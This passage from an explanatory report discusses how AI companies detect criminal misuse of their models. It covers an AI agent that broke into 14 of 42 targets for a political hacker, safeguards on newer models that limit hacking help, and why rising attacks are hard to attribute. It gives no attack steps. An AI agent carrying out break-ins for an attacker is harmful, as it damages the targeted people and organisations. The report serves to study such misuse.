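The companies also see more of some crimes than others. An agent sends the results of each step back to the model, so the company can often tell whether a break-in succeeded. When a person copies out a false news story or a fraudulent message, the company usually cannot see what happens next and has to rely on outside research. Successful attacks by agents are therefore easier to document than successful frauds by text, and attacks that use downloadable models may not appear in any company's records.

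Nobody publishes a count of failed attempts. The political hacker, who succeeded against 14 of 42 targets, is an unusual case because the total is known. But the hacker chose the targets and their order, and Anthropic chose to publish the case, so it doesn't show that agents generally succeed a third of the time. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to help with hacking. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been public for less than three months of the period that the September report covers, and older models were already good enough for many attacks.

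The rise in attacks is hard to attribute to tools, because models improved while access widened. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December 2026, emphasises the models' progress. By the autumn, attackers also had Artex, cheaper open models and a large market in stolen access. To separate these causes, investigators would need to know which model and tools each attacker used, and to compare attackers who used the same model with different tools. Neither the NCSC's statement nor the FBI's warning gives such figures.
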